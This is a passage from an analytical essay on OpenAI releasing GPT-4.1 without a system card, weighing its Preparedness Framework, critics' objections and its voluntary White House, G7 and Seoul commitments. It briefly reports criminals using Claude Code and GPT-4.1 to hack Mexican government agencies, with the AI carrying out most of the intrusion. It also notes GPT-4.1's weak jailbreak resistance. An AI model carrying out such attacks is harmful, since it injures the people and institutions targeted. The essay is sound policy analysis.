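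Every covered model goes through a set of automated tests before release. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can accept them or recommend deeper study, such as tests by outside experts. OpenAI said it was now releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up. These tests seem well suited to a model like GPT-4.1, which arrived between larger releases.

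Unlike its predecessor, the framework also includes a written promise to publish test results. It says OpenAI will "release information about our Preparedness Framework results" "for major deployments", including what it tested, the results for each tracked category and its reasoning for the decision to release. If the model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI will also describe its safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this, for example to protect intellectual property.

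OpenAI does not define "major deployments" or explain how they relate to the deployments that the coverage rule describes. The promise does not mention system cards, which the framework refers to elsewhere as a place to read about earlier tests.

### Whether the coverage rule excuses the missing card

On 14 April, OpenAI's published policy was still the December 2023 framework, not the coverage rule. The framework committed the company to testing often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability. GPT-4.1's gains over GPT-4o were non-trivial, with scores of 48% in competition mathematics, up from 13%, and 55% in repairing software, up from 33%.

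Those gains could have affected a risk rating. Under the old framework, a model could reach Medium for autonomy by completing well-specified coding tasks with basic supporting software. The Safety Advisory Group had rated o3-mini Medium in that category and GPT-4.5 Low. In its April post, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 beat both on a software repair benchmark. One benchmark does not determine a rating, and a Medium rating would not have blocked the release. Still, OpenAI could not simply assume that GPT-4o's rating applied to GPT-4.1.

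The framework in force when GPT-4.1 was released probably required OpenAI to test the model for dangerous capabilities, but it did not require the company to publish the results. The framework therefore allowed OpenAI to omit the system card even without the new coverage rule.

Outsiders could not check Heidecke's comparison with o3 on 14 April, because customers could not yet use o3 and its system card did not exist. OpenAI's staff could make the comparison privately, but anyone outside the company had to compare GPT-4.1 with o1 and o3-mini instead. On 16 April, OpenAI reported publicly that o3 and o4-mini had not reached High in any tracked category. If OpenAI's most capable model was below that threshold, GPT-4.1, which was generally weaker, very likely was too.

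This is a good argument that GPT-4.1 had no plausible chance of reaching High. OpenAI also wrote in the second framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. But the same argument would have exempted nearly every model OpenAI had released, including o1, which the framework names as an example of a covered model. The rule must cover some models that turn out to be safe, because the purpose of the tests is to find out which models are safe.

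Even if the rule had applied to GPT-4.1, its list of examples would not have settled the case. One example concerns frontier models, but OpenAI doesn't define "frontier" in the framework. GPT-4.1 performed better than o1, one of the two models named as examples, at repairing software but worse in mathematics and science.

The example about incremental updates seems closer to fitting GPT-4.1, since the model made large gains over GPT-4o. However, the gains have to be "unexpectedly" significant, and only OpenAI knows what it expected. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the footnote on fine-tuned and distilled models applies. CyberScoop's report treats GPT-4.1 as a fine-tuned model, but according to *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*, OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model. A case this ambiguous would go to the Safety Advisory Group, which neither Amdo nor Heidecke mentioned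 in the statements the press quoted.

Even if the rule clearly exempted GPT-4.1, that would only partly explain why OpenAI published no system card. The rule determines which models need tests for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A system card also reports everyday safety tests, such as tests for refusals and jailbreaks. The rule does not address whether OpenAI should publish those results, and OpenAI did publish results of this kind for GPT-4.1 in May.

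The rule is a better defence of the ChatGPT release on 14 May, because by then the second framework was in force and anyone could compare GPT-4.1 with o3. But the promise to publish results for "major deployments" was also in force. GPT-4.1 mini became the fallback model for every free ChatGPT user that day, which would make it a major deployment if the phrase refers to the number of people a model reaches. If it refers to new capability, OpenAI could reasonably call the release minor.

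## What former staff and safety researchers objected to

Some critics of OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card doubted whether the company had tested the model properly. Others objected that it had published no results, or that it had no stated rule for deciding which models get a card. Critics and reporters often treated these complaints as one, but the evidence for them varies considerably, and OpenAI could answer one without answering the others. Few critics argued that the model itself was dangerous.

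The criticism came at an awkward time for OpenAI. Former employees had recently filed a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and Steven Adler discussed the brief in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

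### Publication, testing and the lack of a rule

Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that OpenAI had not published a system card for GPT-4.1. He told TechCrunch that system cards are the AI industry's main tool for transparency and for describing what safety tests a company ran. He also conceded that each company decides whether and when to publish one, so he was not accusing OpenAI of breaking a rule.

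Nobody disputes that OpenAI published no safety results for GPT-4.1 in April. The best reply to Adler is that a card is weaker evidence than his description suggests, because OpenAI chooses the tests and grades many of them itself. Manton Reece (2025), a developer and OpenAI customer, acknowledged in a blog post that cards give an imperfect picture, but he still valued the transparency and found the missing card "a little concerning". The o3-mini card supports his view, since it included awkward results outsiders would not otherwise have seen.

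In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, Zvi Mowshowitz came closest to complaining about testing. He judged that GPT-4.1 added very little risk to what was already on the market, and for practical purposes he was content with the release. But he hated the precedent. OpenAI had not offered even one sentence saying that it had run its safety tests and found no added risk, so he could only assume that it had successfully applied the safeguards from its other models and that GPT-4.1 met the company's earlier standards.

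He was asking only for an assurance like the one OpenAI gave when it launched GPT-4o without a card. Outsiders can't check such a statement, but it puts the company on record. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.1 a month late, in its 14 May release note about "standard safety evaluations". The note makes it unlikely that OpenAI did no testing, but we can't tell from it whether the company tested for dangerous capabilities.

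Mowshowitz also recalled a time when every model that was plausibly at the frontier came with a card and a full report on precautions, and wrote that those days seemed to be over. OpenAI had not always followed that practice, however, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were earlier exceptions.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted an email about the second Preparedness Framework from Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology. Bogen found it useful that companies share their thinking about risk, but she criticised the framework's focus on frontier models. She argued that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful models. The reporters gave GPT-4.1 as an example.

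When OpenAI co-founded an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, it publicly defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. But the OpenAI statement about GPT-4.1 that TechCrunch quoted did not refer to this definition, and OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 a system card after saying it was not a frontier model. If OpenAI had stated a rule for which models get system cards, outsiders could have predicted whether GPT-4.1 would get one. Even people inside the company may have had trouble knowing what it had committed to. One anonymous former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised", though this comment was about safety work in general.

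Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at the security firm SplxAI, would have judged the need for a system card by how many people were going to use the model. He told CyberScoop that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a sort of successor to its most popular model among businesses, and should have expected them to adopt it widely. A system card covers everyday failures as well as the severe harms that the Preparedness Framework tracks. Wide use makes everyday failures more common, although OpenAI could answer that it doesn't make a model capable of the severe harms.

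### Whether better performance makes a report more necessary

Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch that the large performance gains OpenAI advertised for GPT-4.1 made a safety report more necessary, because a more capable model can pose more risk.

This argument is strongest when a model's gains take it beyond anything the company has tested. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke in effect replied in May that GPT-4.1's gains had not done so, since it did not surpass o3. GPT-4.1 was also weaker in science than o1, whose system card OpenAI had published four months before GPT-4.1's release. A model can improve greatly on GPT-4o and still be less dangerous than other models customers can already use.

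Woodside's argument is stronger for particular skills. GPT-4.1 beat every earlier model in OpenAI's launch comparison at repairing software, a skill relevant to both hacking and autonomy. According to OpenAI, it can also take in a million tokens at once, up from 128,000 for GPT-4o. No test of GPT-4o could have shown how reliably GPT-4.1 refuses harmful requests after half a million tokens, because GPT-4o could not accept that much text. Heidecke said the two models performed "at parity" on standard safety evaluations, but that does not show how safely GPT-4.1 handles very long inputs unless OpenAI also tested it on them.

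### How a cheaper model can add risk

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1 with o3 rests on the assumption that risk depends on a model's maximum capability. Mowshowitz pointed out that a model can also add risk by being faster or cheaper, even if it is no more intelligent. Some kinds of misuse are already possible but cost more than they earn. If the price falls far enough, they become profitable and people start doing them at scale.

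GPT-4.1's prices can illustrate this. Suppose a fraudster wants a million personalised scam emails. For each one, the model reads 500 tokens of instructions and facts about the victim, and writes 300 tokens. The table gives the cost at the launch prices from OpenAI's post, and uses the price Willison quotes for GPT-4o mini.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | A million emails |
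|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00 | $8.00 | $3,400 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.40 | $1.60 | $680 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.15 | $0.60 | $255 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 | $0.40 | $170 |

If one recipient in 100,000 falls for the scam and loses $100, the average email earns a tenth of a cent. The fraudster loses money with GPT-4.1, which costs about a third of a cent per email, but makes a profit with GPT-4.1 mini, which costs less than a tenth of a cent. GPT-4.5 would have been far too expensive. It cost $75 per million input tokens, according to AIN.UA's *OpenAI has introduced a new set of GPT-4.1 models* (2025), so the input alone would have come to $37,500.

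A low price also allows more attempts for the same money. If a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a hacking task, twelve independent attempts give about a 22% chance of at least one success, and sixty give about 70%. At launch prices, sixty attempts with GPT-4.1 mini cost as much as twelve with GPT-4.1. However, a smaller model may be less likely to succeed on each attempt. In OpenAI's launch results, mini nearly matched GPT-4.1 on PhD-level science questions (65% versus 66%) and freelance programming (33% versus 35%), but it repaired 24% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 55% for GPT-4.1.

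OpenAI accepts that cost matters. In the December 2023 framework, it based its persuasion category on the idea that a model makes any content it can produce almost free. It compared the effect of a Medium-rated model on politics and marketing to that of hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. In the second framework, OpenAI counts a harm as new if nobody could previously have caused it at the same scale or for the same cost. But the day after it released GPT-4.1, OpenAI removed persuasion, the category that depended most directly on price, from that framework.

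A later crime is an example of bulk misuse of GPT-4.1. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group hacked nine Mexican government agencies using Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-4.1, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. The security company Gambit Security found that Claude had generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. To make sense of what they stole, the hackers wrote a 17,550-line program that ran data from 305 internal servers through GPT-4.1 and produced 2,597 reports, which they gave to Claude. Gambit's Eyal Sela concluded that AI can let a few people work at the speed and scale of a larger group.

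Sorting stolen files does not take a frontier model, so the case supports the idea that a middling model can be useful to criminals working in bulk. It is less clear that price mattered, since Live Science doesn't give cost as the hackers' reason for choosing GPT-4.1, and other models could presumably have done the same job.

The argument from price is also a fairly weak criticism of this release. GPT-4o mini was already cheap enough for the scam in the example, and rival companies sold small models that cost even less than nano. Criminals have other expenses too, and for someone trying to build a biological weapon, the cost of tokens is trivial compared with that of a laboratory. Mowshowitz's view that GPT-4.1 added little risk seems right. The argument does support publishing refusal and jailbreak results for cheap models, because those results indicate how much a model could be misused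 in bulk.

### The charge about fine-tuned models

Adler also criticized the second Preparedness Framework, a separate issue that reporters covered alongside the missing card. He objected that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, writing on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn reported that he was still happy overall to see an update and acknowledged that it had probably taken a lot of work that wasn't strictly required.

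Adler wanted companies to test versions of their models trained to be as good as possible at one dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. In an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he argued that companies underestimate a model's risk if they never train such a version. Training a model to stop refusing, as OpenAI did with the unrestricted o3-mini, is a milder step because it isn't meant to add skill. Adler wrote that only OpenAI had promised to test task-specific versions. He praised the promise but found limited evidence that the company was keeping it.

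The two frameworks support his claim. In the December 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, because fine-tuning might bring out more of a model's abilities in a given risk category. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its tests should approximate what the expected attacker could get out of the model, using the model's highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what it would do "if the weights will be released". (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can train it further.) OpenAI did not release GPT-4.1's weights.

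Adler was also right that OpenAI narrowed its promise on fine-tuning "quietly." The new framework's change log lists twelve key changes, including giving less priority to safety drills, but its entry on test methods describes the new text as "more detail" and leaves out the narrower promise. OpenAI did not mention it in the post announcing the framework either.

One reasonable defence of the new rule is that people who use a model through an API cannot retrain it as freely as people who hold the weights, so tests of a version that OpenAI has specially trained for bioweapons work may overstate what API users could achieve. The old promise may also have had little effect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis by the site AI Lab Watch, concludes that OpenAI had ignored the part about fine-tuned versions. In a post that CyberScoop quotes, Adler accepted that people could disagree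 about whether such tests were needed, and thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it without following it. But he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed off.

This has little to do with why GPT-4.1 had no system card. OpenAI released the model on 14 April, when the old promise was still in force, so the new wording could not have excused the missing card. Also, the promise was about how to test a model, and OpenAI could have kept it without publishing anything.

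The charge does raise the question of whether OpenAI had tested specially trained versions of GPT-4.1, which a system card could have answered. Microsoft promised in *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry developers* that customers could start fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini later that week. Customers would manage and run the fine-tuned models on Microsoft's platform, which gives them less freedom than holding the weights. Still, OpenAI gives "enabling finetuning" as an example of a change that can bring an existing model under the second framework.

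Some of the confusion comes from the term "fine-tuned model", which can also mean a finished product made by further training an older model. CyberScoop used the term this way for GPT-4.1, and Microsoft described the model as the latest iteration of GPT-4o. An OpenAI footnote says such products ordinarily need no additional safety measures, but Adler criticised a different provision.

### The case for OpenAI

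None of the outside experts quoted by Goldman and Kahn or CyberScoop defended the lack of a system card. Those who praised OpenAI that week praised the new framework. But there is a good case for the company's priorities.

Testers' time is scarce, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before o3 and o4-mini. A biologist or red teamer who spent that week on GPT-4.1 would have been testing a less dangerous model than either of those. Mowshowitz supposed that all the safety testers were busy with the two reasoning models, and found that understandable.

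The AI Lab Watch analysis is generally harsh about OpenAI, but it also argues that delaying a release is costly and usually unnecessary. It recommends a safety buffer, a cautious margin added to test results to allow for abilities that better methods might bring out. If a model stays below the danger threshold even with that margin, the company has less need to finish every test before release. GPT-4.1 seems well suited to this approach, since more capable models had stayed below OpenAI's High threshold. However, OpenAI did not mention a buffer in the second framework or publish an estimate that included one for GPT-4.1.

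Publishing a card for every minor model could also lead readers to give each one less attention. Full cards are long, and probably few outsiders read them closely. If most cards reported no significant change, readers might miss the one that did. OpenAI used similar reasoning in the second framework, where it explained that it had set a high bar for "severe harm" so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

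These are good reasons not to commission weeks of outside red teaming for GPT-4.1, but they hardly justify publishing nothing. OpenAI ran its standard safety evaluations on the model before 14 May anyway, and it had already saved effort on the GPT-4.5 card by reusing old red-teaming prompts. One document could have covered GPT-4.1, mini and nano, just as one card covered o3 and o4-mini. A page or two with the refusal and jailbreak scores, and a sentence on whether OpenAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, would have taken very little time from anyone working on o3.

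## Whether the release broke the 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. OpenAI probably did not break this promise when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. The promise covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and GPT-4.1 trailed several models already on the market. But if "current" refers to July 2023, GPT-4.1 was well past the frontier and OpenAI should have published a report.

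### What OpenAI promised

The text of the promise is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the sixth, the companies undertake to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include:

- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as it can responsibly disclose them;
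- significant limitations in performance that affect what the model is suitable for;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks, such as fairness and bias;
- the results of adversarial testing to find out whether the model was fit to release.

OpenAI's system cards are meant to fulfill this commitment. In its February 2025 update for the Paris summit, OpenAI described their contents in almost the same words as the commitment. The GPT-4.1 launch post was not a substitute because it reported no safety tests, though it mentioned a few limitations, such as a tendency to take instructions literally.

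The companies set no deadline for the reports, so OpenAI could argue that the safety scores it published in May, a month after the release, counted towards its report. The scores alone would still lack the discussion of societal risks that the companies had promised to include.

The scope clause before the eight commitments restricts any promise about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its example is models "overall more powerful than any currently released models", a group that included GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generation, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

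The clause also limits the first commitment, under which the companies have independent experts red-team major new models "within scope". The commitments therefore require neither a report nor outside testers for a model outside that scope.

In its introduction to the commitments, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to test their AI systems before releasing them to the public and to publish the results. It did not limit this duty to frontier models, so OpenAI went against the principle by releasing GPT-4.1 without any safety results. But the introduction is about the purpose of the commitments. What the companies agreed to do is in the list, which is subject to the scope clause.

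### Which frontier GPT-4.1 had to beat

The "current" frontier could mean the frontier when the companies made the promise or the frontier when a company releases a new model. In September 2023, eight more companies signed a version with a different comparison, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It covers models that are more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The September version did not bind OpenAI, which had signed in July, but it helps in interpreting the earlier one.

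| Version of the clause | What GPT-4.1 had to beat | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023, with the frontier fixed at signing | GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan | Yes |
| July 2023, with the frontier moving | Every model on the market on 14 April 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1 | Probably not |
| September 2023, with the comparison moving | OpenAI's own best model on 14 April 2025 | Probably not |

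GPT-4.1 easily exceeds the fixed frontier. In the launch post, OpenAI did not compare it with the original GPT-4, but wrote that the new models outperformed GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, "across the board". Even GPT-4.1 mini would probably be covered by the commitments, because OpenAI said it matched or exceeded GPT-4o in its intelligence tests.

If the frontier advances with each stronger model, the commitments required a report on GPT-4.1 only if it was more powerful "overall" than every model already released. Its record score on questions about long videos would not be enough. It was behind Google's and Anthropic's best models at repairing software, and behind o1 in mathematics and science. Comparing it only with models that do not reason at length would not show that a report was required either, because GPT-4.5 still beat it at science questions and at following difficult instructions.

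The September test gives the same result, because o1 was OpenAI's own model. OpenAI's deep research had also scored higher than GPT-4.1 at repairing software, the area where GPT-4.1 compared best with OpenAI's other models, although the two scores came from different test set-ups.

The example in brackets is the best evidence for a fixed frontier. In a document from July 2023, "currently released models" most naturally means models released by then, and the text names them. A fixed standard is also easier to check, and it suits the purpose of the commitments, since a model that can help someone plan an attack keeps that ability when a competitor releases a better one. The usual reply is that a model adds little risk if people can already get a more capable one elsewhere.

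There are more reasons to think the frontier moves. The companies were making promises about future models, and they intended the promises to last until regulation replaced them, which could take years. "Frontier" ordinarily means the most advanced point at a given time. The named models follow the words "e.g." and "including", which mark them as examples. If the companies had wanted GPT-4 to be the permanent standard, they could have written "more powerful than GPT-4".

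A fixed frontier would also have excluded few models by April 2025. It would have let in a small, cheap model like GPT-4.1 mini, so the word "significant" would have been almost the only limit on the promise.

The September version also supports reading the clause as a comparison that a company repeats for every release. It names no models, so a fixed standard would have required readers to work out which model was each company's best on the day it signed. The change from comparing models with the whole industry's to comparing them with the company's own best suggests that the drafters had noticed a weakness in the July version. Several of the new signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not competing to build the most powerful general model, so an industry-wide test might never have covered anything they made.

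Outside readers seem to have assumed that the threshold would rise as models improved. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described the pledge as covering models "more powerful than the current state of the art at the time". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien's commentary on the July announcement, treated the clause as a definition of frontier models and did not discuss whether the standard would stay at GPT-4.

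On balance, a moving frontier is the better interpretation, and under it OpenAI did not owe a report on GPT-4.1. Oddly, though, this interpretation never requires a company to report on a model that comes a close second, however dangerous it is, and it lets a company release its strongest model with a report and then release slightly weaker ones without any. The companies also did not say how to measure which model is more powerful "overall", so in practice each company decides for itself whether its promise applies.

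### Whether an API launch is a public release

The promise covers only "public releases", and in April GPT-4.1 was available only through the API. OpenAI could have argued that a release to developers is not a public release. Its own wording slightly supports this argument. In October 2023, OpenAI described putting DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT as its "first major public release of a new model" since signing the commitments.

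That was only an example of a public release, though, not a definition. OpenAI wrote in the launch post that the three GPT-4.1 models were "available now to all developers", so this was not a private trial. The companies' reason for the promise also applies to API models. They acknowledged that people should understand the capabilities and limitations of AI systems "they use or interact with", and someone who talks to a shop's chatbot is interacting with the model behind it. If API launches did not count, a company could sell the world's most powerful model to any business that wanted it without publishing a report.

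OpenAI had a good defence only on the frontier test. It would have had trouble disputing the other conditions, because it presented GPT-4.1 as part of a new series of models and ended its post by calling it "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI".

The question about the API stopped mattering on 14 May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. But OpenAI had released o3 by then, so GPT-4.1 was even further behind the frontier than it had been in April.

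### Who made the accusation

None of the named critics quoted in the press on GPT-4.1 accused OpenAI of breaking the White House commitments. Steven Adler accepted that publication was up to each company. Thomas Woodside based his argument on the model's performance, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, based his on past practice. Miranda Bogen came closest when she criticised the use of technical definitions of "frontier". But she was objecting to the kind of clause OpenAI relied on, and a company can comply with a clause that its critics consider too narrow.

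On 9 April 2025, five days before GPT-4.1 came out, Fortune published an accusation of this kind, mainly about Google. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, apparently breaking its promises to the US government. They also reported that OpenAI had published its deep research card weeks late, and that critics had found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail.

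Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, called these failures "particularly disappointing" because the companies had volunteered to produce such reports. His criticism therefore covered OpenAI's conduct over deep research but could not have been about GPT-4.1. His comments are easy to confuse with Bogen's because they worked for the same organisation.

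The case against Google was stronger than any case against OpenAI over GPT-4.1. Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". By Google's own account, the model was beyond the industry frontier of both 2023 and 2025. Nolan and Kahn judged that the commitments almost certainly covered it.

Google did not dispute that it should publish safety information. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still had not published it. OpenAI, by contrast, maintained that GPT-4.1 did not need a separate report.

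Gemini 2.5 Pro also helped OpenAI's case. If the scope of the commitments moves as new models are released, they covered GPT-4.1 only if it outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on the market. Google's release therefore raised the threshold for other companies before Google had met its own obligation to report.

OpenAI itself brought up the White House commitments. When CyberScoop asked the company later in April to clarify its policy, a spokesperson cited a 2023 blog post that was limited to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The wording matches the post in which OpenAI republished the July commitments. CyberScoop presented the phrase as a statement about where OpenAI would focus its safety testing, but in the commitments it determines which models the companies' promises cover.

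The spokesperson's reply makes sense only if the frontier is updated as new models come out, since GPT-4.1 was clearly more powerful than the models on the 2023 list. CyberScoop did not report that the spokesperson explained this or named the models that GPT-4.1 had failed to surpass.

The reply is sound as an answer about the White House commitments. It explains less about OpenAI's wider practice, because GPT-4.5 was probably also outside a scope that changes over time, and OpenAI still published a full system card for it.

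### OpenAI's other promises

OpenAI gave its broadest description of its reporting in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, dated 26 October 2023, shortly before the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI (2023) wrote that a "key part of our approach to accountability" was publishing a system card "for new AI systems that we deploy". This wording does not require a system to be significant or to outperform anyone else's. GPT-4.1 was a new AI system that OpenAI deployed, so on a plain reading it should have had a card.

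However, OpenAI phrased the statement as a description of its approach, not as a promise. It listed the system cards it had published before July 2023, for GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, and the two it had published since, for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's image input. It also said that its voluntary commitments covered DALL-E 3. This does not show which date's frontier the commitments refer to, because DALL-E 3 was an advance on DALL-E 2, the image generator on the 2023 list.

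Eleven days after describing this practice in its October statement, OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, which apparently never had its own system card. If the statement was a firm promise, OpenAI would have broken it with that release, long before GPT-4.1.

In the same month, the G7 countries adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to the passage Nolan and Kahn quote, developers should publicly report the "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" of advanced AI systems. This covers more systems than the White House text does, because a system can be advanced without being more powerful than all others. A model that OpenAI recommended for software engineering and legal work would presumably qualify as advanced.

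It is less clear how firmly the code bound OpenAI. Bankston referred to pledges companies made in 2024 to comply with it, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies did not sign up to it in the way they had signed some national commitments.

OpenAI took part in the reporting process for the code. Its report is dated 15 April 2025, the day TechCrunch reported that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card. In the report, OpenAI wrote that it publishes system cards "for our frontier models and other significant launches". This wording is again wider than the White House text, and it is consistent with the inclusion of GPT-4.5 among the examples. It is hard to reconcile with the lack of a separate card for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had called a significant step forward one day earlier.

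In the next, less strict paragraph of the report, OpenAI wrote that it "typically" releases cards for significant launches that "advance the frontier of capabilities or that present novel net-new risks". GPT-4.1 arguably did neither, and "typically" allows for exceptions. This was the closest OpenAI had come to stating a rule that would explain the missing card. Johannes Heidecke gave a similar explanation a month later, but the spokesperson's April statement, as TechCrunch quoted it, did not mention new risks.

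In May 2024, OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nolan and Kahn quote a pledge to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of safety evaluations. Under the commitments, companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should share the withheld details with their home governments, and explain how outsiders such as governments and academics are involved in assessing the risks of their models.

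The Seoul pledge goes further than the White House text by involving governments and having companies explain the role of outsiders. It is weaker on publication because the passages Nolan and Kahn quote do not require a separate report for each new model, and the exception for commercial secrets is broad. OpenAI could plausibly have met the pledge with its Preparedness Framework and the system cards for its main models.

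OpenAI's update for the Paris summit in February 2025 added little, and in it OpenAI wrote that it remained committed to the promises it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It described system cards as something it regularly publishes "for new frontier AI systems", which is much narrower than the October 2023 statement about every new system it deployed. This wording may still be slightly wider than the White House text, because a model could be at the frontier without surpassing all others.

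The release of GPT-4.1 without a system card is therefore hardest to reconcile with the October 2023 statement and with the phrase "other significant launches" in the G7 report, both of which describe OpenAI's practice. In the White House commitments, OpenAI expressly promised a report for each model covered, but the scope was much narrower.

### A study of how companies kept the promises

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the highest score of any company for keeping its White House commitments, but their study doesn't cover GPT-4.1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They scored 16 companies on every indicator: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that signed that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

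A company received a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator required, and nothing otherwise. The researchers did not use leaks or press reports. They searched for evidence by hand and with a language model. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic came second with 80.0% and Google third with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3%, although Wang and colleagues give 54% in the conference version's abstract.

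A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments. Most of them did not require companies to publish evidence, so a company could have kept one privately and received no points for it. Public reporting was the exception, because companies had promised to publish.

OpenAI did less well on the public reporting commitment than its overall rank suggests. It satisfied five of the seven indicators, while Anthropic satisfied all seven and Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia six each. The researchers found that the o1 system card described several safety challenges but did not cover the model's limitations comprehensively. OpenAI also lost a point because its usage policies listed prohibited uses but not suitable ones. By this standard, even a full system card of the usual kind for GPT-4.1 might not have contained everything the companies had promised.

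Wang and colleagues quoted both versions of the scope clause but did not try to decide which models it covered. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed one flagship per company, the model they judged most prominent or capable. They chose flagships because the September version refers to each company's most advanced model, the July version names several companies' flagships, and many companies base most of their AI products on their flagship. They acknowledged that the clause might also cover other models.

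The researchers collected information only up to 31 December 2024, three and a half months before OpenAI released GPT-4.1. They based most of OpenAI's scores for public reporting on o1. A later cut-off might not have changed this, because GPT-4.1 would have counted only if the researchers had chosen it as OpenAI's flagship.

The method also cannot detect the kind of failure that critics saw in GPT-4.1. The companies promised reports for "all" significant new models within scope, but a company could earn full marks by publishing a good report on its flagship and nothing on any other model. Neither OpenAI's high score nor the two points it missed are therefore evidence of whether the GPT-4.1 release broke the commitments.

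The study is more useful for explaining why the argument is hard to settle. Wang and colleagues found the commitments vague and noted that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them. They recommended that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For the scope clause, that would have meant setting the comparison date and the tests for deciding which model is more powerful.

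### Whether the promises still applied in April 2025

After Joe Biden's presidency ended in January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded his executive order on AI. The commitments were the companies' own promises and had never been part of the order. They remained in place after the change, as Wang and colleagues write.

According to the text of the commitments, the companies intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". No such regulation bound OpenAI in the United States when it released GPT-4.1, since the American laws on safety reports came later. If anything, the removal of federal rules delayed the commitments' expiry.

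OpenAI also continued to act as though the commitments applied. In the Paris update, written after the change of president, OpenAI listed the system cards it had published "since signing the voluntary commitments", beginning with DALL·E 3. The DALL·E 3 card predates the Bletchley summit, so OpenAI must have meant the White House commitments of July 2023. In April its spokesperson cited the scope clause to CyberScoop, which would have been an odd defence if the company believed the commitments had ended.

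The commitments still had no legal force and carried no penalties. The White House had called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Even if GPT-4.1 had been within scope, OpenAI would have risked only its reputation by publishing nothing, and an administration that wanted less regulation of AI had little reason to object.

The administration later changed course. In June 2026 it introduced nominally voluntary reviews of new models, according to Semafor. A government review before release is different from a public report, so it would not obviously replace what the companies had promised in 2023.

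## What tests after the release showed about GPT-4.1's safety

Between April and August 2025, a security firm, independent researchers, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.1. The model refused plainly forbidden requests about as reliably as GPT-4o did, but it was weak against jailbreaks and more willing than o3 to help with harmful requests. A typical system card would have included the jailbreak scores, which OpenAI collected routinely, but probably not most of what the outsiders found.

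### SplxAI's financial chatbot

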